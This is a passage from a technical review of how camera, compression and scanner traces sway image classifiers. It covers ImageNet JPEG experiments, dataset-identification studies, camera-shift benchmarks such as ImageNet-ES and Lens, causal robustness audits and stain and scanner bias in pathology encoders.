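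JPEG settings and object classes are very weakly linked, with a V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with a thousand classes, and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. In a club with two birds and two cameras, a V of 0.047 would mean that the large camera took about 52% of the heron pictures and 48% of the sparrow pictures.

Part of this small link may be due to chance. A class with about 1,300 pictures never matches the overall mix of settings exactly, and this alone would produce a V of about 0.028 in ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-21k has fewer pictures per class, so chance would produce a V of about 0.039 there. If the published figures don't correct for this, the link beyond chance is still stronger in ImageNet-21k, at about 0.054, than in ImageNet-1k, at about 0.038.

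Stojnić and colleagues then compared ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k versions of four network designs. The 21k versions encoded more about processing and cameras, and these traces interfered more with their recognition of objects. This fits the hypothesis but is only a correlation. ImageNet-21k also has about 11 times as many pictures and over 20 times as many classes, and the training methods differed slightly. Telling thousands of similar species apart may require finer detail, which could make a network more sensitive to camera traces even if JPEG settings were unrelated to class.

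### Strengthening the link in steps

To test the cause, Stojnić and colleagues created the link themselves. They re-saved every ImageNet-1k training picture at one of 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels from 75 to 95, each with two ways of storing colour). They randomly assigned one setting to each class. Each picture received its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. They trained a new ResNet50 on each of seven versions of the dataset, with *p* ranging from 0 to 100%. V is roughly equal to *p*, so a *p* of 10% makes the link about twice as strong as the natural one.

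The setting can't identify a class by itself, because about 45 classes share each setting. Even with *p* at 100%, a network that read the setting perfectly and ignored the scene would be right only about 2% of the time. But the setting can help distinguish similar classes. With *p* at 20%, a setting is 6.5 times as common in the classes linked to it as in the others.

| | As *p* rises |
|---|---|
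| Probe for JPEG settings | rises from near chance |
| Accuracy on test pictures with the same link | rises |
| Accuracy on the original test pictures | hardly changes at first, then falls |
| Distraction (how far matching traces sway the answer) | rises |

The pictures showed the same objects in every version and only their JPEG settings differed, so the link between class and setting must have caused the dependence. The effect also appeared in two vision transformers, a different kind of network, and when the researchers linked classes to 13 picture sizes instead of JPEG settings. Giving some classes their own fixed setting and the rest random ones seemed to increase sensitivity more than spreading a partial link over all classes. A collection in which a few classes each come from a single source may therefore be riskier than one in which every class comes slightly more often from a particular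 source.

The experiment gives less evidence about how much harm the natural link does. Accuracy on the original test pictures did not drop noticeably while the link was weak, and ImageNet's natural link is weaker than most of those in the experiment. The network trained on untouched ImageNet-1k encoded JPEG settings better than the one with *p* at 0. A probe identified the settings from its features 37.3% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the natural link, but it may also be because every class contains pictures at all 22 settings when *p* is 0, which teaches that network that the setting doesn't matter.

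More surprisingly, as the link between JPEG compression and class grew stronger, probes also became better at identifying resizing, the camera's maker and its aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to class. In tests of object recognition, the models also became more sensitive to these traces. This is probably because compression, resizing and camera processing all alter fine detail, so a network that has learned to keep such detail for one purpose also keeps it for others.

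Measurements inside the network support this explanation. ResNet50 processes a picture in five blocks, and Stojnić and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each. The probes predicted JPEG settings well after the second block and better after the third, whether or not the training data strongly linked those settings to class. In later blocks, the probes became less accurate for the network trained on untouched ImageNet-1k but kept improving for the one trained with a strong link. Resizing followed the same pattern, although only JPEG settings were linked to class.

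Early layers thus pick up camera traces regardless of training, because they respond to edges and texture. Training mainly affects whether later layers keep the traces. The probe results alone would show only that a network encodes the traces, but the network that kept them also depended on them more for its answers.

### From JPEG settings to cameras and captions

Many current encoders learn from captions instead of class labels. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, still have a record of their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that settings vary with topic. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

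The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. They sampled the first set at random, which kept the natural link between topics and camera data. For the second, they took each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO and kept only pictures from its 40 most common topics. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination. They then trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each set with CLIP's method.

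| Training set | Cramér's V | Distraction | Recognition of ImageNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | 0.396 | highest | worst |
| Natural link | 0.255 | usually in between | in between |
| Weaker link | 0.166 | usually lowest | best |

Two other network designs gave consistent results. Probe accuracy did not clearly follow the link, so the networks differed more in how much camera traces affected their answers than in how easily a linear probe could detect the traces. These V values can't be compared directly with ImageNet's because the settings and topics differ.

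The evidence that the link caused the effect is good but weaker than in the JPEG experiment. The researchers controlled which pictures each network saw, but they could not change the aperture of an existing photograph, so the three sets contain different pictures. Limiting each combination of settings to 40 topics may also remove unusual scenes, such as a bird photographed indoors at a long exposure, and a network might recognise objects less well simply because it saw fewer such scenes. The topics were about equally common in all three sets, which reduces this problem, but a set could still have fewer unusual scenes within a topic.

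The blur from a wide aperture may also correlate with certain captions, such as those about weddings, because photographers use it for portraits. The distraction test helps here because both pictures in each pair show the same object.

### Training on generated pictures

Training on pictures that never came from a camera might avoid camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues tried this with images of the ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text. They saved every image at the same high JPEG quality so that the final file settings could not reveal the class.

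The resulting ResNet50 was still sensitive to camera traces. A probe identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% and 63.4% for the network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The traces also had a similar effect on its object recognition. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its own training photographs, including their links to content. For example, a generated image of a bird might have the noise and blur of a real bird photograph.

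Another possible explanation is that a network trained on pictures saved at only one JPEG setting has not learned to ignore other settings, so it may respond to a change of setting even if it never used JPEG traces as a shortcut. Looking for camera traces in the generated pictures, or saving those pictures at random settings before training, could separate the two explanations. Either way, the result shows that replacing photographs with generated pictures is not enough to make a network insensitive to processing.

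### Which collection did a picture come from?

The link between traces and content can be hard to see within one collection, but comparing collections makes it easier to see. In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed Name That Dataset, a game in which a program must identify which collection a single picture came from. Liu and He (2024) repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with modern networks and three large collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. YFCC contains photographs that users uploaded to Flickr, while the other two contain captioned pictures from the wider web.

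The network was right 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty researchers who tried the task averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% of the usual number, reached 72.4%.

Liu and He considered whether the networks were using invisible traces such as those left by JPEG compression. They added noise, blurred the pictures, altered the colours or reduced the resolution, and trained new networks on the altered pictures. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that such traces were not the main cue.

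Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these alterations left signs of each picture's original size largely intact. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, which are usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels before a network receives them. Enlarging a picture from 100 pixels makes it soft, while shrinking one from 640 pixels leaves it crisp. Most of the pictures the networks got wrong had sizes common in more than one collection. This is a correlation, but the researchers also ran several interventions.

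The first experiment tested networks trained to name the collection an image came from, using textures that showed no objects. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when they were originally 100 pixels across, a common size in that collection. When they were originally 640 pixels across, it assigned only 226 to DataComp and 510 to CC, where that size is more common. The two other networks behaved similarly. This is clear evidence that the networks rely on resolution, at least for images with no other content.

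Next, the researchers shrank all pictures to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, which makes the signs of resizing more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. The drop roughly indicates how much resolution matters, but shrinking also destroys fine detail of the scene. Liu and He had shrunk pictures even further, to 64 pixels, and accuracy fell by only 6 points, perhaps because they trained on a hundred times as many pictures.

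Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the difference between each picture and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. These networks did slightly better than those trained on the originals, at 88% to 89%. But the difference images still contain the edges and fine texture that the copies lost, and a person could recognise many objects from those.

### Do the collections differ in content as well?

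Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the pixel-level information from images in the same three collections and measured how well a classifier could still identify each image's source. On the unaltered images, their classifier reached 82.0% accuracy after a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
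|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Picture compressed by a neural network and rebuilt | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of estimated distances | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
| Short written description | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

The written descriptions are the best evidence that the content differs, because text has no JPEG blocks or resizing marks. Another model wrote them from the pictures, so a few may mention blur or low image quality, but they mostly describe the subject. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products, logos and plain backgrounds. The rebuilt pictures are weaker evidence because rebuilding may remove compression marks but probably doesn't remove blur.

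Saleknia and Sabokrou nevertheless estimate that the difference in content is small. They computed features with DINOv2, an encoder that is relatively insensitive to camera traces, and clustered them into three groups without using the source labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of pictures. As a control, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a network that sharpens detail, then tested whether the trained classifier and the clustering could distinguish them from the originals. The classifier was right 95% of the time even though the content was the same, while the clustering was right 50% of the time, which is chance.

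The control shows that a trained classifier can exploit resolution alone, but it doesn't rule out that unsupervised grouping misses some differences in content. Suppose one collection contains only dogs and vans, and another only cats and buses. A program that sorts the pictures into two groups will probably separate animals from vehicles. Its groups would then match the collections no better than chance, even though the content of any picture is enough to identify its source. Allowing up to ten groups did not improve the match much in the real data, but ten is few for millions of varied web pictures. The 66% for written descriptions is therefore a better lower limit than the 47% on what content can reveal.

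Neither study reliably separates the effect of content from that of traces, and subtracting the accuracies wouldn't do so either, because the two kinds of cue overlap. This overlap also makes shortcuts possible. If product pictures mostly come from small web images and landscapes from large Flickr files, merging the collections links resolution to subject. A network trained on the mixture can use either cue, just as it could use the JPEG settings that Stojnić and colleagues assigned to classes.

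Zeng and colleagues also found that image generators reproduce such differences. They trained a separate generator on each collection, and a classifier then identified the source of the generated pictures with 77.6% accuracy. This makes it more plausible that Stable Diffusion reproduces camera traces, although the classifier may have relied on the pictures' subjects instead.

### Recognising a class from 5% of the picture's frequencies

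Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from low ones for broad changes in brightness to high ones for fine texture. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a trained network to recognise a class. At each of six stages, they tried many random selections of 60% of the remaining frequencies and kept the selections that gave the best results for the class. This left about 5% of the frequencies at the end (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

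In one study, a class counted as subject to a frequency shortcut if the network recognised more than a threshold share of its pictures from certain frequencies alone. With the threshold at half, 22 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes qualified for ResNet18, 33 for ResNet50, 54 for a vision transformer, and 142 for CCT, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. With the threshold at 90%, only one to three classes qualified per network.

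One of these was "window screen", where ResNet18 recognised 66% of the complete pictures but 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network relies mainly on a few frequencies for the class and has not learned its other features. However, the score covers only pictures that really show window screens. If the filter leaves a mesh-like pattern in any picture, the network might classify every filtered picture as a window screen and score just as well. Applying the same filter to pictures of other classes would show whether this happens.

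Filtering a picture shows that the remaining frequencies are sufficient, but not that the network needs them when the rest of the picture is present. Wang and colleagues also didn't change the training data, so their experiment doesn't establish why the networks learned these patterns.

Networks generally did better on shortcut classes than on others when tested on ordinary photographs, even with added noise or blur, because the texture was still there. They did worse on shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. The shortcut classes may also differ from the others in difficulty. CCT had the most shortcut classes, but it was about as accurate as ResNet50 on normal photographs and more accurate on noisy and otherwise degraded ones (57.7% against 48.9%). So a network can use frequency patterns heavily and still have learned other features.

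A frequency shortcut can come from the object itself rather than the camera, as with zebra stripes, which have a characteristic frequency. But compression, sharpening and resizing all change fine texture, so a network that recognises a class by that texture may change its answer when the processing changes. Wang and colleagues did not separate the object's own texture from texture that the camera added. Re-saving pictures of shortcut classes and other classes at several JPEG settings would show whether the shortcut classes are more vulnerable to compression.

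## How is robustness to a change of camera tested, and can the tests be trusted?

Re-saving a photograph at a different JPEG quality changes the processing but not the scene. Changing only the camera is much harder, and researchers have tried four experimental designs.

| Design | What stays the same | What else changes | What a drop in accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one camera's dataset, test on another's | The model and the task | Scenes, light, labelling rules | The model doesn't transfer to the new dataset, for whatever reason |
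| Alter finished pictures | The scene, the light and the original capture | Nothing | The model is sensitive to that alteration, which a real camera might not produce |
| Simulate the camera | The virtual scene and all other settings | Nothing | The setting matters, if the simulation is accurate |
| Photograph the same target repeatedly | The target and, in a studio, the light | Slight differences in framing or focus, and anything a print or screen adds | The setting or camera matters for that target in that studio |

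With any of these designs, accuracy can also drop because the new pictures contain less information.

### Testing on another dataset

The easiest test is to train a model on one public collection of images and try it on another. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Network Generalization* with a car detector and three collections of street photographs, KITTI, BDD and Cityscapes. They also trained the detector on three collections of computer-generated streets. The detector is now old, and each version was trained on only 3,000 pictures, so its scores are little guide to how current models perform, but the experiments still show clearly what each kind of test can establish.

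The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the cars with few false alarms.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BDD | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Cityscapes | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ISETAuto (simulated) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Synscapes (simulated) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
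| SYNTHIA (simulated) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The KITTI detector's drop from 0.90 to 0.25 overstates its dependence on KITTI's camera. KITTI's annotators labelled only cars at least 25 pixels high, so the detector never learned to find smaller ones, which count as misses in BDD. The type of scene also affects scores. Within BDD, a detector trained on city streets scored 0.69 on other city streets and 0.66 on highways, and detectors trained on daytime pictures did poorly at night.

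The detector trained on BDD did well on Cityscapes, but the one trained on Cityscapes did poorly on BDD. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the BDD pictures came from many types of camera and the Cityscapes pictures from only one. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so the table isn't enough to confirm it.

### Altering finished pictures

Digital alterations avoid these problems because the scene and the labels stay the same. They are realistic for compression and resizing, which are applied to finished files in practice too. They are less realistic for exposure and sensor noise, which act before the camera clips, rounds and compresses the values.

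A model might cope well with digitally darkened pictures and still fail on photographs taken with a shorter exposure, or the other way round, because a shorter exposure can record detail that digital darkening can't recover. Suppose a sensor can't record more than 100 units of light, and two patches of sky send it 120 and 180. It records both as 100. Halving the brightness of the finished picture gives 50 for both patches, so the sky stays blank, whereas halving the exposure time gives 60 and 90, so the clouds are visible.

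### Simulating the camera

A simulation can change one property of the camera while keeping the street the same. Liu and colleagues built 4,000 virtual city scenes and simulated a camera with a sensor based on a real automotive chip. They trained a detector on pictures from each version of the camera and tested it on pictures from the others. The table shows four of these comparisons. Bit depth is the number of binary digits per reading, so 8 bits allow 256 brightness levels and 10 bits allow 1,024.

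| Camera A / camera B | A to A | B to B | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome, 8 bits / 10 bits | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Colour without demosaicing, 8 bits / 10 bits | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Exposure set for the road ahead / for the whole frame | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Monochrome / colour filters, both 10 bits | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

"A to B" means trained on A and tested on B. The first row is good evidence of dependence on the camera. Each detector scored 0.79 on its own monochrome camera but did worse on the other one. Both cameras therefore recorded enough to find the cars, so lost information can't explain the drop. The cause may simply be brightness, because if the detectors received the readings without rescaling, the 10-bit pictures would have looked about four times as bright as the other camera's.

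The exposure row has a different explanation. When the exposure was set for the whole frame, a bright sky made the cars too dark, so the pictures were harder for every detector. Detectors scored 0.71 on these pictures whichever camera they had trained on, and the detector trained on them did well on the better-exposed pictures.

However, a detector can score low on its own camera even when the readings contain the information it needs. Demosaicing raised the 8-bit colour score from 0.38 to 0.80 without adding information about the scene, so the unprocessed readings must already have contained enough to find the cars. The network couldn't learn to use that information from 3,000 pictures. With 10 or 16 bits, demosaicing made no significant difference.

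Pixel size also had an uneven effect, with detectors transferring well to cameras with smaller pixels than in training but poorly to cameras with larger ones. On the high-resolution Cityscapes images, training with a simulated pixel size of 1.5 micrometres gave a score of 0.58, compared with 0.45 for 6 micrometres.

Whether these results apply to real cameras depends on how accurate the simulation is. In the earlier table, ISETAuto, the collection made with this simulator, transferred to real photographs about as well as some real collections did, and it beat Cityscapes on BDD by 0.47 to 0.42. The two other simulated collections did much worse, so realism matters. But this comparison shows only that the simulated pictures are useful for training, not that the simulated effect of, say, bit depth matches the effect in a physical sensor.

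In *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025) combine simulation with real capture. They recorded outdoor routes at several exposure times at once, and use these photographs to calculate how the view would look at any other exposure time. The calculated images differ from real ones by less than 1.78%. Researchers can therefore compare exposure methods on the same drive, although the approach covers only exposure, not other differences between cameras.

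### Photographing the same target again

Real captures need no assumptions about how a camera works, but they are slow to collect. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, automated the process for ImageNet-ES by photographing ImageNet pictures on a television in a dark room. They warned that a glowing screen doesn't interact with light as real objects do. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed 1,000 of the pictures on plastic sheets for ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The third collection, SNAP, uses real objects.

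| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse | SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2,000 pictures on a screen | 1,000 printed pictures | 100 arrangements of objects |
| Lighting | lamps on or off | six combinations of two lamps | 1,000 or 10 lux |
| Shutter speeds × ISO values × apertures | 3 × 3 × 3 for testing, 4 × 4 × 4 for validation | 3 × 3 × 3 | 18 × 7 × 5 |
| Auto-exposure shots per target and light | 5 | 5 | 1 |
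| Photographs | 202,000 | 192,000 | 37,558 |

Each studio used a single Canon camera, so the three collections test a change of settings but not a change of camera.

ImageNet-ES does show how poorly digital alterations can represent real ones. When Baek and colleagues added two strong methods of digitally altering pictures to the basic ones used in training a ResNet50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, a popular test with digitally added blur, noise and other faults, but fell slightly on ImageNet-ES, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training partly on real captures, without digital alterations to colour or texture, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Those captures came from the same screen and camera as the test pictures, so some of the gain may not carry over to other equipment.

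In SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 23 image classifiers and 16 object detectors, as well as the chat models described earlier. Only two of the classifiers did about as well on SNAP's images as on ImageNet. This is weak evidence about cameras, because the objects in the two datasets differ too. For example, most ImageNet phones are over fifteen years old, and classifiers trained on them failed to recognise modern ones. Comparing a classifier's answers across a group of near-identical pictures of one scene is more informative. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of these groups.

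SNAP also has a human baseline from 43 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Their average accuracy was 66%, while the best chat model reached 77%. But many of the pictures were almost black, and people could only guess. On well-exposed pictures, people reached 89% and the best model 80%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed this gap. An average over a full grid of settings can therefore mislead, because it includes many exposures that no photographer would choose.

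### Letting the model choose the exposure

Cameras set exposure automatically to please people. Baek and colleagues proposed choosing it to suit the model instead, with a method called Lens. The camera photographs the scene at each available setting *p*, and the model assigns each possible class *c* a probability. Lens keeps the picture with the highest probability for any class:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \max_{c}\ P(c \mid x_p).$$

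Lens needs no labels and no retraining, but it fails when a model is confidently wrong. If the model correctly classifies a bird as a heron with 70% confidence at the right exposure, but as an egret with 90% confidence at a bad one, Lens picks "egret".

The table gives average accuracy over 12 models. On the original picture files, the same models were right 90.7% of the time.

| How the exposure was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
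|---|---|---|
| Camera's auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best single setting, in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beats auto exposure by more than 25 points in both collections, but there are reasons to be cautious about this result. On ImageNet-ES, a random setting also beats auto exposure, which suggests that the camera's auto exposure handled a bright screen in a dark room unusually badly. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, one fixed setting does almost as well as Lens, so choosing a new exposure for each picture adds little.

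The last row exaggerates what better exposure could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if the model gets it right at any of the 27 settings. A model that was right 20% of the time, independently at each setting, would score 1 − 0.8²⁷, or 99.8%. A real model's answers are less independent across settings, but luck probably explains some of the 95.4%, because that is higher than the accuracy on the original files, and photographing a screen can't add information about the object.

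Taking all 27 pictures took 2.41 seconds, while a faster version that keeps only short exposures took 0.16 seconds. The faster version lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small network, on ImageNet-ES-Diverse from 39.6% to 31.4%, still more than the 19.9% it reached with auto exposure.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of one confident mistake by voting over several exposures, favouring those whose features resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. With a CLIP model, its accuracy was 87.85% on ImageNet-ES and 67.28% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, compared with 82.45% and 61.13% for Lens alone. Combining Lens with other ways of adapting the model narrowed the gap to 2 or 3 points. Digitally varying the hue, saturation and brightness of auto-exposure pictures lowered the accuracy of all seven adaptation methods tested on ImageNet-ES.

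### Twenty pictures photographed again

All these results come from one laboratory's two studios. In November 2026, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues checked whether Lens would keep its advantage elsewhere (*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*). They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse, reprinted them, and photographed them with a Sony camera under five levels of light. They used the same 27 manual settings and 12 models.

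They had to guess some details because the original researchers hadn't published exactly how they prepared the prints. They therefore used two print sizes and two levels of zoom. A typical picture on a letter-size page is about 2 cm wide at the smaller print size and 13 cm wide at the larger.

| Photographs of the same 20 pictures | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting, in hindsight | Best setting for each picture and model, in hindsight |
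|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% | 74.58% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% | 94.67% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% | 95.75% |

Lens beat auto exposure by more than 20 points on the released photographs but was slightly worse in all four new setups. Choosing the best exposure for each picture in hindsight still gained 8 to 25 points over auto exposure, while the best single setting gained almost nothing. Part of the gain from choosing per picture is luck, but a better method might achieve some of it.

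The first two rows suggest that the original advantage arose because the released auto-exposure photographs were unusually poor and therefore easy to beat. Auto exposure did 25 points better in the new small-print setup than on the released photographs, while Lens and both hindsight methods did only 3 to 5 points better. Yuan and colleagues describe the released auto-exposure photographs as darker and blurrier than their own.

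They offer four possible reasons: the quality of the prints and crops, the area over which the camera measured light, the lamps, and the camera itself. The second could matter because, when a small picture lies in the middle of a white page, the camera may choose an exposure that suits the page and leaves the picture too dark. Lens would avoid this error because it chooses among manual settings. However, the new small-print setup also had a white page, and its camera measured light over the whole frame, so this can't be the full explanation unless the two cameras give different weight to parts of the frame. Nobody can settle the question without the original uncropped photographs.

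When the targets are printed, a model may fail because the print is small and blurry. Auto-exposure accuracy on the same 20 pictures ranged from 28% to 88%, and in the new setups print size made the biggest difference. Scores on photos of prints can rank methods within one studio, but they don't measure how well a model would cope with poor exposure outside the studio.

With only 20 independent pictures, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and repeating the pictures under five lights doesn't add independent ones. The differences of 0.6 to 1.6 points between Lens and auto exposure are too small to show that Lens is worse. The evidence that Lens lost its 20-point lead is much stronger, because the comparison used the same pictures and models each time. The sample wasn't unusually favourable to auto exposure, since Lens leads by a similar margin on the full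 benchmark.

The averages also hide differences between models. Lens improved EfficientNet-B0 by 2 to 9 points in all four new setups, but made DINOv2-g, one of the strongest models, 4 to 5 points worse. Lens might still be useful for small networks.

In a trial with real objects, auto exposure beat Lens by 62.50% to 51.39%. But each vision model was tested on only 12 cases, four scale models under three lighting conditions, so the gap is between one and two cases. The hindsight score of 97.92% means even less, because it counted a case as correct if any of 288 settings worked, and it accepted any of 118 dog breeds for the dog. A model guessing at random among its 1,000 classes would name a dog breed about 12% of the time, and would almost certainly name one at least once in 288 pictures.

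### When capture settings depend on one another

In ordinary photographs, high ISO and dark rooms go together, so a simple comparison doesn't show whether noise from the high ISO or the darkness itself makes a model do worse. In a studio, testers can separate the two effects by combining any light with any camera setting.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures taken in bright and dark rooms. In bright rooms, a model is right on 90% of low-ISO pictures and 85% of high-ISO ones. In dark rooms, the figures are 60% and 55%. High ISO lowers accuracy by 5 points in both. But if nine in ten bright-room pictures have a low ISO and nine in ten dark-room pictures have a high ISO, overall accuracy is 87% at low ISO and 58% at high ISO. Someone who compared only these totals would attribute a 29-point loss to ISO.

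Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented a way to separate such effects at the WACV conference in 2026. An auditor first draws a graph with an arrow from each factor to everything it influences, such as from light to ISO and from ISO to the image. The graph shows which other factors the auditor must take into account. The quantity of interest is the average causal effect,

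$$\text{ACE} = E[M \mid do(V = v_2)] - E[M \mid do(V = v_1)],$$

where *M* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *V* is the factor. The term "do" means setting the factor deliberately instead of selecting pictures that happen to have that value. In the example, the average causal effect of high ISO is −5 points. To estimate it from existing pictures, the auditor trains a simple model to predict from the capture conditions whether the vision model will be right. The auditor then changes one condition for every picture and averages the change in the prediction.

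Drenkow and colleagues tested this with ten invented sets of conditions, each combining five digital faults that influenced one another. They could set each fault directly, so they knew the true effects. Their estimates of these effects were off by less than 1 percentage point on average. When the graph wrongly omitted four arrows, the average error increased by less than half a percentage point.

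The tests also revealed a weakness of ImageNet-C, which applies each of its faults alone. Mild noise of one type lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only fault, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the mixed sets. Part of the reason may be that a picture the model already gets wrong can't lower its accuracy further. The damage a fault does alone may therefore be a poor predictor of the damage it does in real photographs, which often have several faults.

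So far, the method has worked only on simulated data. It assumes that the auditor has recorded every factor that affects both the setting and the model's accuracy, but real datasets rarely include all this information. Kotseruba and Tsotsos could recover shutter speed, aperture and ISO for only 3.3% of the 1.3 billion images in 13 popular datasets, and even those records seldom include the lighting.

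### A procedure for a sound test

These problems suggest a practical procedure for testing whether a model depends on the camera:

1. **Photograph the same real scenes with every camera.** Keep the light and viewpoint the same, as Ramos and colleagues tried to do for PairCams, and as pathologists can do by putting one tissue slide through several scanners. Take at least two pictures with each camera. About 400 scenes bring the margin of error for a score down to 5 points.
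2. **Count changed answers as well as accuracy.** If 12% of answers differ between two cameras and 4% differ between two shots from the same camera, the change of camera accounts for roughly 8 points. Accuracy alone can miss this, as with the bird club's blended classifier.
3. **Reverse the pairing of camera and class.** Train one copy of the model on pictures that link camera and class, as in the bird club, then test it with the cameras swapped. Train another copy on the same number of pictures with no such link. If only the first copy fails, the pairing caused the failure.
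4. **Keep some cameras out of training.** Test them on the same scenes as the familiar cameras, so that new scenes can't cause the drop. Use several unseen cameras, because a single one may happen to resemble a camera from training.
5. **Show the same files to people.** If they can name the bird and the model can't, the picture contains enough information and the fault lies with the model. If they can't name it either, the camera may have lost the detail, and that picture should count separately. Give people enough time to look, since a fifth of a second underestimates what they can see.
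6. **Repeat part of the test in another place.** Use different lamps and different copies of the objects, and publish the uncropped photographs with all their settings so that others can trace any disagreement.

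## Do medical models read the scanner instead of the patient?

Hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients, so medical image collections often link the camera to the label, as in the shampoo experiment. A cancer centre has more patients with tumours than a small clinic and may also have a different scanner. If the diseased cases in a collection come from the centre and the healthy ones from the clinic, a model can predict the disease by recognising the scanner.

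In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, images also carry traces of how the slide was prepared. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, mounts it on glass and stains it with dyes, and a slide scanner then records it at high magnification. The thickness of the slice, the dyes, and the scanner's optics and software all vary between laboratories. Only the scanner's contribution is a sensor artefact. The stain is a real property of the slide, but differences between laboratories' dyes give no information about the patient.

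The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections of such slides, has tissue from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. A slide's code alone therefore identifies the cancer, so Cramér's V between code and cancer is exactly 1.

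The codes overstate what a model can gain, because an institution that supplied several cancers has several codes. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used five cancers in its test, and two of the institutions it examined had supplied all five. Recognising the institution therefore narrows the choice of cancer but doesn't always settle it. TCGA also had a central programme for digitising slides, so much of an institution's signature may come from cutting and staining rather than from its scanner.

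### Neighbours from the same cancer or the same centre

De Jong and colleagues took 2,000 small patches from TCGA slides of five cancers and five centres, with most cancers coming from several centres. They ran the patches through ten pathology encoders and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their Robustness Index compares two counts over all patches:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}.$$

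Suppose a patch has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Other cancer | 4 | 1 |

Five of the patch's neighbours have the same cancer and eight come from the same centre, so the index is 5/8, or about 0.63. In this encoder, the centre affects patch similarity more than the cancer does.

Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow reached 0.93, and Phikon-v2 only 0.74. The index compares the influence of the cancer with that of the centre, but doesn't measure how strong either is. Even an encoder that arranged the patches at random would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset are as likely to share a cancer as a centre (21% in each case).

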